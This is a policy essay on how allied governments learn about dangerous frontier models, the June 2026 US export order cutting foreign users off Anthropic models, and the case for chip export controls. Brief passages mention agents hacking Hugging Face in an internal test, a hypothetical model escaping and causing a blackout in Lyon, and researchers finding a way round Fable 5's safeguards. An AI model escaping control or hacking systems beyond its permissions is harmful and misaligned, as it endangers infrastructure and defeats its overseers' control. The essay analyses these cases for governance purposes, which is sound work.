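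Other events count against the AI Futures Project's forecast that European officials would probably know nothing about risky internal use of a model. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during an internal test, and both companies answered the Commission's formal requests. The duty to report incidents can evidently cover a model that is not on sale, but it did so only after the agents had hacked another company, and it failed in the case of RubyGems.

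The claim about fines remains untested. OpenAI and Anthropic still want European customers, so their cooperation in 2026 is weak evidence of how a company would behave once it no longer needed those customers. If a company refused to pay a fine, or left Europe to avoid one, that would be much stronger evidence for the AI Futures Project's view.

Even then, the AI Futures Project suggests, officials at the AI Office might detect a secret model by piecing together indirect evidence, including the developer's own risk forecasts. If a company had predicted a highly dangerous model for the spring and then released nothing, the office would know what to ask about. Whether it got an answer would again depend on the research exemption.

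### What three capitals would learn about one dangerous model

Suppose that on 1 March a developer in San Francisco discovers that an internal model can break into power and water systems in many countries at once. The model has not attacked anyone, and the developer does not plan to release it. The table shows what three allied governments would learn if the developer did only what it was required to do.

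| | The model stays internal | The model escapes and cuts off power locally | The developer releases the model locally |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | Nothing, unless the developer invites AISI to test it | The blackout, but perhaps not its cause | Whatever the developer publishes, plus AISI's findings if it had access |
| Brussels | Forecasts filed earlier; answers to formal questions, if the research exemption does not block them | An incident report to the AI Office and national authorities | A full model report within three weeks |
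| Tokyo | Nothing, unless the developer or another government passes it on | The blackout, but perhaps not its cause | Whatever the developer publishes or offers |

The UK government could learn the most on 1 March itself. AISI has the staff to test the model and has worked with American developers before, so an invitation could lead to results quickly. But AISI has no right to be invited, and the developer or the US government could prevent an invitation. American testers might pass on a warning, as governments planned at Bletchley, but that plan covered models that a developer was about to release in the other country, not internal models.

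The EU has stronger rights, but they would not help it on 1 March. The developer owes no model report because it has not released a model. There is also no incident, because nobody has suffered harm. The AI Office may have a forecast, made months earlier, that such a model was likely around that time. It could respond with a formal request, and the developer's lawyers could reply that the model is for research.

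If the model escaped on 10 March and cut off the power in Lyon, the developer would have to report it to the AI Office and the French authorities within days. The Code's examples include a model that helps to attack critical infrastructure, so a developer that followed the Code would report the incident even if its lawyers objected that a blackout repaired by evening is not "irreversible", as the Act's definition requires. Without the report, French officials would know about the blackout but might never learn that an AI model had caused it.

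If the developer instead released the model in Europe on 1 April, its report would be due by 22 April, when attackers could already have been using the model for three weeks. The report might also lack the most useful pages if American law classed the attack methods as a national security secret.

Japan is in the weakest position of the three because it has neither the EU's legal rights nor the UK AISI's long record of testing American models. Japan's institute might hear from British or American colleagues, if they were free to share what they knew. Otherwise, Japan would find out only through a public announcement or an attack.

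The developer could do much better than this at little risk by telling the US government as soon as it discovered the ability, and then sending the same short warning to the national cybersecurity agencies in Britain, Japan and the EU. The warning would name the kinds of equipment at risk and suggest defences, but leave out the method of attack. AISI could test the model on the developer's own secured machines, with no internet connection. Once the repairs were ready, the developer could publish them for every country. All of this would depend on the US government allowing the warnings, so the developer should ask for permission before it has such a model.

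## Can the home government stop a developer from sharing a model with allies?

It can. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of its two newest models, including those in allied governments, and the company complied within hours. The order lasted 18 days. The White House had already been using less formal means to influence who had access to Anthropic's models, and it seems to have continued afterwards.

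### The scramble for Mythos

Anthropic announced on 7 April that only selected organisations would get its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The first recipients included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026). They were to find and repair flaws in their own products before attackers had anything comparable. By early June, the roughly 50 partners in the scheme, called Project Glasswing, had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

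Organisations outside the scheme wanted the same head start. Finance ministers and central bankers met in Washington that month for the International Monetary Fund's spring meetings, and Mythos dominated their discussions. The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026) quoted Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, calling it "a very serious challenge for all of us". Large US banks had access by then, but European banks did not. Reuters' *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* (2026) suggested that they would get it soon. Joachim Nagel, the head of Germany's central bank, argued in Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026) that all relevant institutions should have the model, partly because banks without it would be at a competitive disadvantage.

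In May, European banks still had no access to Mythos. Anthropic agreed instead to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators that Bailey chairs, on the threats the model posed to banks, according to Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* (2026). Semafor reported that Anthropic had refused EU regulators access to Mythos, while OpenAI had offered the EU its latest model. Three Japanese banks reportedly got Mythos after the US Treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister. If the meeting and the access were connected, the US government was already helping to decide which allies could use the model.

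The US government was also trying to limit the number of users. The Next Web's *Europe’s finance ministers are about to discuss an AI model* reported that the White House told Anthropic it opposed a plan to add about 70 organisations. The White House did not order Anthropic to drop the plan. On 2 June, after several weeks of work with the government and others, Anthropic announced that it would add about 150 organisations.

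ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, was to be one of the new users of Mythos. It would have been the first EU body to use it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The European Commission had negotiated for months and sent officials to San Francisco in late May to settle the terms, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud*.

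### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a stronger model. Claude Fable 5 had extra safeguards against hacking and went on general sale. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of Glasswing partners.

The order arrived three days later, on a Friday. It covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early testers, including Cisco and the security company Dragos, kept the older Mythos Preview, but that the order blocked the access Anthropic had offered ENISA.

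The British government spent the weekend lobbying for an exemption, but a source close to President Trump told *The Telegraph* that there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026) cited an administration official who told the *New York Post* that exempting any country would be "completely illogical", since the aim was to protect American technology. At a dinner on the first evening of the G7 summit, representatives of several members suggested to the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that "trusted partners" among allied countries or companies might get access. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* reported that they reached no agreement.

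Lutnick approved access for some trusted partners on 26 June, but they were American. A source told Reuters that more than 100 US companies and institutions could use Mythos 5 again (*US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*, 2026). Their foreign employees could use it too, as could Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, remained unavailable.

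The same day, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers approved by the administration. The government had requested the limit but not ordered it. OpenAI expected a wider release within weeks and objected to the arrangement becoming "the long-term default", according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). OpenAI did not name the customers, so it is unclear whether any were foreign.

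The government lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a fragile truce. Mythos 5 came back more slowly. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had restored the model for a set of US organisations and was still working with the government on access for its other partners, including international ones. At least one allied body did get access, since Britain's AISI was testing Mythos 5 in July.

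Anthropic no longer needed an export licence to add a foreign partner, but it may still have needed White House approval. In July, CNBC reported that the White House was now deciding which companies could use the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), this covered the partner lists for Glasswing and for Daybreak, OpenAI's equivalent. The White House replied that participation was voluntary. That may be legally true, but a company that had lost its two best models a month earlier would hesitate to decline.

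### Two accounts of the cause

Both sides agree that the order came after researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, reported a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards. They disagree about how serious the bypass was.

David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of technology advisers, described the problem as making a cyberweapon usable. He said the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed export controls only when the company refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents his account alongside Anthropic's. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that the government based the decision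 on its own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

Anthropic says the method was narrow and revealed only minor, already known flaws. The government had given it no written details, and Anthropic thought that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. It later tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. It still trained a new filter, which it says blocks the method in over 99% of cases.

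The technical evidence favours Anthropic. The tests were its own, but more than 80 cybersecurity leaders signed a letter against the controls, and Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford, said almost nobody in the industry saw a factual basis for them. Christakis writes in *The Anthropic episode* that some of the officials involved reportedly came to think the document that had alarmed them was misleading. The administration has a better case on procedure. If Anthropic did refuse a request to pause, officials who believed they faced an emergency had few gentler options left. Anthropic did not mention such a request in its statement of 12 June.

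Some observers suspected that the order was a vendetta against Anthropic. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company earlier in the year after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, welcomed the order as further proof that the blacklisting was right. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 two weeks later suggest that the order was not purely a vendetta, although OpenAI received a request rather than an order.

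### How export law reaches a model

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence to export something. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says Commerce has regularly sent them to American makers of chips and chipmaking equipment about particular Chinese customers. This letter applied to every foreign person in the world. Kessler said that other departments had not reviewed it and did not need to. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the letter as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

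Commerce gave two legal grounds for the controls, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A 2018 law, the Export Control Reform Act, lets the department place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The second ground does not obviously explain why the department would keep a model from users in allied countries, such as a British hospital.

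Sending a controlled item abroad is an export. The law also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Under these rules, it is hard to decide what a user receives when a model answers a question.

The regulations apply most clearly to model weights, because whoever receives them has the technology itself. But users of Fable 5 never received its weights, which stayed on Anthropic's servers. Controls on the weights alone would therefore have affected mainly Anthropic's foreign staff, including some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. It is less clear whether the regulations cover individual answers. They define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, so Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks an answer that helped somebody carry out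 a cyberattack could arguably count.

The order went further and covered any use of the models. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described this as stretching laws about transfers of technology to cover mere use. In formal opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the export control bureau had said that using software over the internet was not an export. The House of Representatives also passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access under the law, which suggests that the law did not already cover it.

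The government's best reply is probably that access allows distillation. If a rival can copy a model by collecting enough of its answers, then giving it access slowly transfers the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds with a comparison to software. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet giving that version to a foreigner in the United States is not an export under the rules. If the possibility of laborious copying doesn't make that an export, it is hard to see why it should make access to a model one.

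I think the critics have the stronger argument, but it did little to help Anthropic. The company disagreed with the order but obeyed it the same evening. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later. Courts rarely settle a new question of law in a week, and a developer in crunch time may not have much longer than that. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) doesn't settle the question either, because that November rule concerns remote use of chips and servers.

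### What a developer may still tell an ally

The order required a licence for the two models but did not forbid Anthropic from discussing them. The company published its own account of the dispute that night, which foreign officials could read. The table is a rough guide, inferred from the rules described above, to what a US developer could share under a similar order. Other laws, such as those on classified information, might be stricter.

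| What the developer shares | Would export law stop it? |
|---|---|
| A warning that a model can break into a certain kind of equipment | Probably not, because the ally gets neither the model nor a method |
| Software repairs published for everyone | Probably not, because the rules exempt widely available software |
| A working method of attack that the model found | Possibly, if it counts as information needed to use a controlled item |
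| Use of the model over the internet | Yes, without a licence, unless a court rejects the government's reading of the law |
| The model weights | Yes, without a licence |

Export law is therefore least likely to block the short warning that a developer should send first. Anthropic's agreement to brief the Financial Stability Board shows that such a warning can reach regulators whose banks don't have the model. But a warning is a poor substitute for access, because a bank that knows Mythos can find flaws in its systems still has to find them without the model.

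A developer could apply for a licence on an ally's behalf, but the answers Britain received suggest that an application in June would have failed. The developer could not safely have gone through an American partner either. Greenberg Traurig warned companies that they might break the rules if their foreign staff or contractors accessed the models indirectly, for example through an office tool that sends questions to Fable 5.

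### How allied governments reacted

Britain has no frontier model of its own, and its hospitals, financial firms and government researchers lost access to Fable 5 without notice. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said the ban affected defence because the most capable models were now used in drones and cybersecurity. The government already had a £500 million fund for British AI developers, and the ban strengthened the argument for it. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned about relying on a single provider.

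The European Commission said that the controls "should not be discriminatory" and that Europe needed more technological independence, according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). French politicians from Jordan Bardella on the far right to Jean-Luc Mélenchon on the far left drew the same conclusion about independence. The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) reported that France's and Germany's intelligence agencies turned to European suppliers.

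Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, disagrees with the many Europeans who called the order a "kill switch" aimed at them. By most accounts, the government first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model for everyone, including Americans. It had no quick legal way to force this, because US law has no recall power for AI software and the president's emergency economic powers require a largely foreign threat. The government could use export law, but that applies to foreigners. In his view, this is why the allies lost access.

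The events of 26 June weaken that argument. Its best evidence was that Americans had also lost access to the models, but that stopped being true of Mythos 5 once more than 100 US organisations had regained access and their allied counterparts had not. Even if Christakis is right about the motive, his explanation should not reassure allies much. As long as export law remains the fastest way to restrict a model, foreigners will be the first to lose access whenever the US government becomes alarmed, for whatever reason.

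The nationality rule is also a poor security filter, as Christakis points out. It shut out a French engineer defending a power grid but not an American criminal. He also warns Europeans not to conclude that they are better off without such models, because their banks and hospitals need the models to find flaws before attackers do. Europe also has too little compute to build a replacement quickly.

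Karnofsky worried that an official who heard an alarming briefing might decide to race for more powerful AI. In June, allied governments drew a similar conclusion from losing access. If they act on it, anyone trying to arrange a pause will have to bring together more frontier developers in more countries.

### Would the government do it again?

US officials have defended the order and kept the option open. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, said in July that the government did not want cyberattacks on its own critical infrastructure or that of its allies (Seth, 2026, *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep*). He was presenting the order as protection for the countries it cut off. It might have protected them from attackers using Fable 5, but it also took away a tool their defenders were using, and their governments had no say in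 the decision.

An executive order that Trump signed on 2 June asks developers to give the government new models up to 30 days before release and to agree with officials on which trusted partners get them early. Compliance is voluntary. When a congressman asked what would happen if the next company declined, Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

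In October, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, agreed in an interview that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. He said that Anthropic had been under controls within two hours of refusing to pull back its model (Stan 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). Michael is also a vice chair of the White House's AI task force, responsible for relations with developers. Disciplining American companies has little to do with exports, but if the government uses export controls for that purpose, allied users can lose access to a model because of a dispute they have no part in.

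### What the playbooks assumed

The playbooks that advise sharing models with other governments treat it as the developer's decision. Karnofsky would have Magma, his hypothetical AI developer, choose recipients by how cautious they are. Anthropic did something similar with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, but the US government undid it within two weeks of the offer.

A developer most needs to warn its allies when a model can do something dangerous, which is also when its home government is most likely to restrict the model.

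Knowledge that allies gain before an order is harder to take away. AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, so its staff still knew what they had found after the order, while ENISA was still waiting for its turn. A developer that wants an allied agency to understand its models should therefore start with the current ones, even if they are not alarming yet, so that the agency has trained people and a working channel when a more dangerous model arrives.

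Allies can keep their access only if the home government agrees. The exemption of 26 June shows that Commerce will exempt named organisations, including their foreign employees, once it trusts them. A developer could propose a similar list of allied cybersecurity agencies and grid operators before the next emergency, much as *Sovereign by necessity?* recommended to governments. The developer should also build a way to confirm which organisation is using a model. Anthropic could not sort its users in June, so even an exemption for Britain might have taken time to implement.

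When the controls ended, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to important new models, staff to work alongside official testers, and a large amount of compute for government research. It made no comparable promise to any ally, though it hoped the arrangement might become a template for global coordination. In September it left AISI out of the early testing of Mythos 5.1. A developer making such promises could ask in return for a standing licence to brief and equip a few allied agencies. The government might refuse, but the allies would then have time to make other plans.

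## Should a developer support export controls on AI chips?

The US government has used export law to keep advanced chips from China since 2022, and first used it against a particular frontier model in June 2026. A developer has a fairly good case for supporting the chip controls. The controls probably lengthen the American lead by months, though, and that time makes people safer only if someone uses it for safety work.

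### How fewer chips become a longer lead

The controls are meant to leave Chinese companies with fewer and weaker chips than they would otherwise buy. A training run that uses 100,000 chips for a month would take about ten months on 10,000 of the same chips, and by then its methods might be out of date. In practice, a company that is short of chips trains a smaller model and runs fewer experiments beforehand.

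A chip shortage also limits how much people in China can use AI. Every answer from a model takes computing time, so a Chinese developer has to divide its chips between serving customers and training its next model. Once AI systems do most AI research, the limit on use could matter more than the limit on training. A country with a tenth of the chips could run only about a tenth as many of these systems, even if it had stolen the weights of the best American model.

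If export controls work as intended, US companies stay further ahead and can slow down without being overtaken. A company with an eight-month lead could stop for three months to fix a dangerous fault and still be ahead when it resumed. The weakest point in the argument is that nothing in the export rules requires a company to do this.

### From the 2022 rules to the 2026 bills

The Commerce Department introduced the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. Sellers needed a licence to send China any chip above set limits for computing speed and for the speed of its links to other chips, and the department would normally refuse to grant one. The rules also covered machines for making advanced chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, whose slower links kept them within the limits. DeepSeek trained the model behind its January 2025 breakthrough on H800s. The department tightened the limits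 in October 2023 to cover these chips, and Nvidia then released a weaker chip, the H20.

In its final week, in January 2025, the Biden administration tried to extend the controls to the rest of the world, partly to stop Chinese companies from getting chips through third countries. Its AI diffusion rule let 18 close allies buy chips freely, limited how many most other countries could buy, and kept China shut out. The Trump administration announced the rule's repeal in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, arguing that it would have burdened American companies and offended friendly governments.

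President Trump's policy on sales to China has changed several times. In April 2025 his administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 there. It relented in July, and in August it arranged to take 15% of the revenue. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%. A year later the government still allows H200 sales to China case by case, but Nvidia has stopped selling the chip there, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Nvidia still cannot sell Blackwell, its next generation of chips, in China.

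*Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in June that officials suspected Chinese companies had obtained Blackwell chips despite export controls by buying them through overseas subsidiaries. A Chinese company can also rent chips in another country and use them over the internet, so no chip enters China.

The Commerce Department moved against such rentals on 16 November 2026. The Associated Press's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reported that overseas data centres serving companies from China and certain other countries must now identify their end users. The rule also requires new licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk that buyers will pass the chips on. Companies with sales under way have 90 days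 to get these licences, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Singapore is also a member of the international network of AI safety institutes, so a US developer may ask for cooperation from a government that its own government distrusts on chips.

Congress is considering three further measures, which its leaders plan to attach to the annual defence bill. Faisal describes what each would do:

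- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict remote access to advanced chips, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to align their own rules.

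Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that China objected when the measures entered the bill in July. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed them for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). None of the three measures was law by 5 December. If the ban on Blackwell sales took effect at the end of the year, it would last until at least mid-2028, which includes the year in which Lifland and colleagues expect AI to become able to replace a company's research staff.

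### What a compute advantage is worth in months

A simple formula shows how a lead in chips could become a lead in time. Suppose that capability depends on compute alone, that US developers have R times as much compute as Chinese ones, and that compute on both sides grows g-fold each year. Chinese developers reach today's American level once their compute has grown R-fold. That takes t years, where g^t = R, so:

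lead in years = ln R / ln g

With R = 8 and g = 4, the lead is 1.5 years, because Chinese compute grows fourfold in the first year and doubles in the next six months, for an eightfold increase. If American companies sold China enough chips to double its compute, R would fall to 4 and the lead would shrink by six months, to one year.

Chip exports to China would shorten the US lead slightly more if chips were scarce. If the US had 80 units of compute and China had 10, and ten of the American units went to China instead, the ratio would be 70 to 20, or 3.5, and the lead would be about 11 months.

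Fourfold growth a year is a reasonable assumption. Belfield thought in 2024 that the largest training runs could grow 10,000-fold between GPT-4's release in 2023 and 2030, which is about 3.7-fold a year.

However, the formula gives too long a lead. With g = 4, the tenfold advantage in compute that IFP estimates would put American models 20 months ahead, but IFP estimates that they are only about eight months ahead. An earlier comparison by the research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models had lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14.

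Better algorithms could explain most of the difference. If the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of a each year, and developers in both countries learn the new methods at the same time, the lead becomes ln R / ln (g × a), because Chinese developers catch up through better methods as well as more chips. IFP thinks a may be ten or more. With R = 10, g = 4 and a = 10, the lead is 7.5 months, close to IFP's eight. All three inputs are rough, so such a close match is partly luck, but it suggests that the second formula is the better guide.

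| US compute relative to China's | Lead if only compute grows (fourfold a year) | Lead if shared algorithms also improve (tenfold a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 20 months | 7.5 months |
| 8 times | 18 months | 6.8 months |
| 4 times | 12 months | 4.5 months |
| 2 times | 6 months | 2.3 months |

Under the second formula, sales that cut the ratio from eight to four shorten the lead by just over two months instead of six. Secrecy could make a bigger difference. If Chinese developers learned each new method six months late, a tenfold advantage in compute would give a lead of about 11 months, nearly four months more than if they learned it at once. A developer that lobbies for chip controls but guards its research badly neglects the part of the lead it controls directly.

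Neither formula includes distillation, which would shorten the lead further. Stealing a model could erase the lead for that model in a day, though the thief would still have fewer chips to run it and train the next one. The national ratio also does not account for how each country divides its chips. Several American companies share the US total, so if one Chinese developer received a large part of its country's chips, the gap between it and any one of them would be much smaller than tenfold.

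Automated AI research would have two opposing effects on the lead that a compute advantage gives. If methods improved a hundredfold a year, a tenfold advantage in compute would give a lead of under five months, because Chinese developers who learned those methods would catch up sooner. But the country with more chips could also run more artificial researchers, and it would pull further ahead if it kept their discoveries secret. Which effect would be larger depends heavily on security, and formulas with fixed growth rates cannot settle it.

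### Smuggled chips, rented chips and Chinese factories

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he believes people are smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) called this his first acknowledgement that advanced chips had been smuggled to China. In May 2025 he had said there was no evidence of any diversion. Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026) reported that he maintained Nvidia had complied with the controls. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) reported that he blamed a "very complicated" supply chain.

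Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a company in Singapore that rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. Johnson cites reports that Megaspeed made $12 billion in deals with Nvidia and that some of the chips may have gone to China. Singapore has investigated whether Megaspeed falsely declared where servers were going, and Malaysia is investigating whether chips brought into the country later left it. Huang denies that he believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. It isn't yet clear how many chips reached China, but the case shows that a single doubtful customer can be very large.

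The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Its central estimate was 140,000. Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department told Congress in June 2025 that the Chinese company Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Nvidia, by comparison, was selling millions. Smugglers may therefore have supplied China with about as many AI chips as Huawei, its leading domestic maker, did, and many of the smuggled chips were better.

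These figures are old for such a fast-moving industry, and Chinese output has probably grown since. Kessler warned Congress against taking comfort from the number, because China was catching up quickly. He also runs the controls, so a low estimate of Chinese output reflects well on his bureau.

Smuggling weakens the controls without making them useless. Suppose China could double its compute if it could buy chips freely, and that smuggling increases it by a quarter. On either formula, smuggling undoes about a third of the benefit of the controls. Renting could do more damage because it is easier to expand. In Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, Scott cited reports of Chinese developers using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. A developer can train on a rented chip just as well as on one it owns,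 though the US can cut off access to a rented chip later.

Nvidia has built software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling. About four days before Scott endorsed the bills, it was still optional for many foreign customers, but Nvidia has since said it will require cloud companies outside the US that specialise in renting out AI chips to use it. Huang argued in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that no company can stop smuggling alone and that industry and government have to work together. This is true, but it also supports the Chip Security Act, since a tracking requirement that covered every seller would not depend on one company's willingness to police its customers.

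### Would selling chips keep China dependent?

Huang argues more broadly that the US benefits most when the world builds its AI on American technology. Engineers who use Nvidia chips write software for them, which makes it hard to switch to another supplier. If Nvidia can't sell in China, Chinese developers have to write for Huawei's chips instead, and Huawei gets the money and experience it needs to improve them. In May 2025 Huang called the controls a failure and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years.

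The controls have surely given Chinese companies more reason to buy domestic chips, but it is less clear that selling to them would remove that reason. China was subsidising its chip industry long before 2022, and in September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese regulators had told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for them. If China discourages purchases even when they are legal, it is unlikely to abandon its own chip industry because Nvidia's chips are better.

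China's progress depends on chipmaking machines as well as customers, and existing controls still let it get some of the equipment and servicing it needs. The MATCH Act addresses this gap. Chip controls alone create demand for Chinese chips, which machine controls make harder to meet. A developer that wants a lasting lead therefore has more reason to support both together than either alone. The drawback is friction with the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies would lose business because of a US decision.

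Huang told the Senate that America should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. Most supporters of the controls would agree, but that standard is low. The US would meet it with 10% more compute than China, which would give it a lead of 25 days under the simpler formula.

### What the controls cost American companies

Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion in a recent quarter from selling less advanced chips in China, according to Faisal, though it has told investors not to expect revenue from there. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year. Lost sales leave these companies with less to spend on research, which could eventually slow American AI progress as well.

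This objection is weak while buyers elsewhere want every advanced chip that Nvidia can get made. Nvidia can then sell a chip barred from China to another customer, possibly an American developer, and lose little. The objection would be stronger if demand fell and factories had spare capacity, because Nvidia would then lose the whole sale and the research money it would have provided.

Developers bear little of this cost and may gain from it, because they face fewer competitors for the chips. But the bureau that enforces chip controls also ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June 2026. A developer that lobbies to give the bureau wider powers and more staff risks having them used on its own models.

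### Who would spend the lead on safety?

Export controls do nothing for safety if American companies use their whole lead over China to race each other. A leading US developer's nearest rival is usually another US developer, perhaps weeks behind, while Chinese companies are months behind. If OpenAI pauses for three months, it may lose its position to Anthropic or Google DeepMind long before a Chinese company overtakes it, and chip controls don't change that.

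Anthropic has made two conditional commitments to delay a highly capable model. One depends on Anthropic being the only company with such a model, which keeping chips from China cannot achieve while OpenAI has a comparable one. The other depends on every competitor's precautions, so chip controls might help by reducing the number of competitors.

OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026 is some evidence that companies will give up a little time. Either a four-month or an eight-month lead would easily cover a pause that short, so the pause provides little evidence about the value of a longer lead. Nobody has yet used several months of a lead over China for safety.

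A lead over China could still be useful if the US government made all US developers slow down together. They would then lose no ground to each other, and the size of the lead would limit how long they could safely wait. A developer that supports chip controls for safety reasons should therefore also support such a rule, and tell the public in advance how much of the lead it would be willing to give up. Otherwise, its position on chips is hard to distinguish from an attempt to hold back a competitor.

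### Keeping chips from rogue actors

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats export controls mainly as a way to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small pariah states, so the case for controls need not depend on a lead over China. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

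"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that neither superpower could probably hold a large lead without being attacked. A state that feared a rival's superintelligence would sabotage the project, first through spying and cyberattacks and later, perhaps, through strikes on data centres. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. On this view, a growing American lead could provoke an attack instead of providing extra months for safety research. The threat of sabotage may not deter terrorists, who are less predictable, so governments have to limit what terrorists can obtain.

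Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. A seller would apply for a licence that names the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers. Buyers with a good record could be exempt if they reported every resale or move. Inspectors would compare the chips in a data centre with the declared inventory, and tamper-evident cameras would help them check that nothing had left. Officials would also verify the disposal of old chips, so that nobody could declare them broken and resell them.

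Chips could help enforce export controls. A chip can work out its location by measuring how long signals take to arrive from several known places. This is accurate to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country. The chip could then disable its main functions if someone had moved it to a prohibited country. Companies could add these features to existing chips through firmware, the software closest to the hardware.

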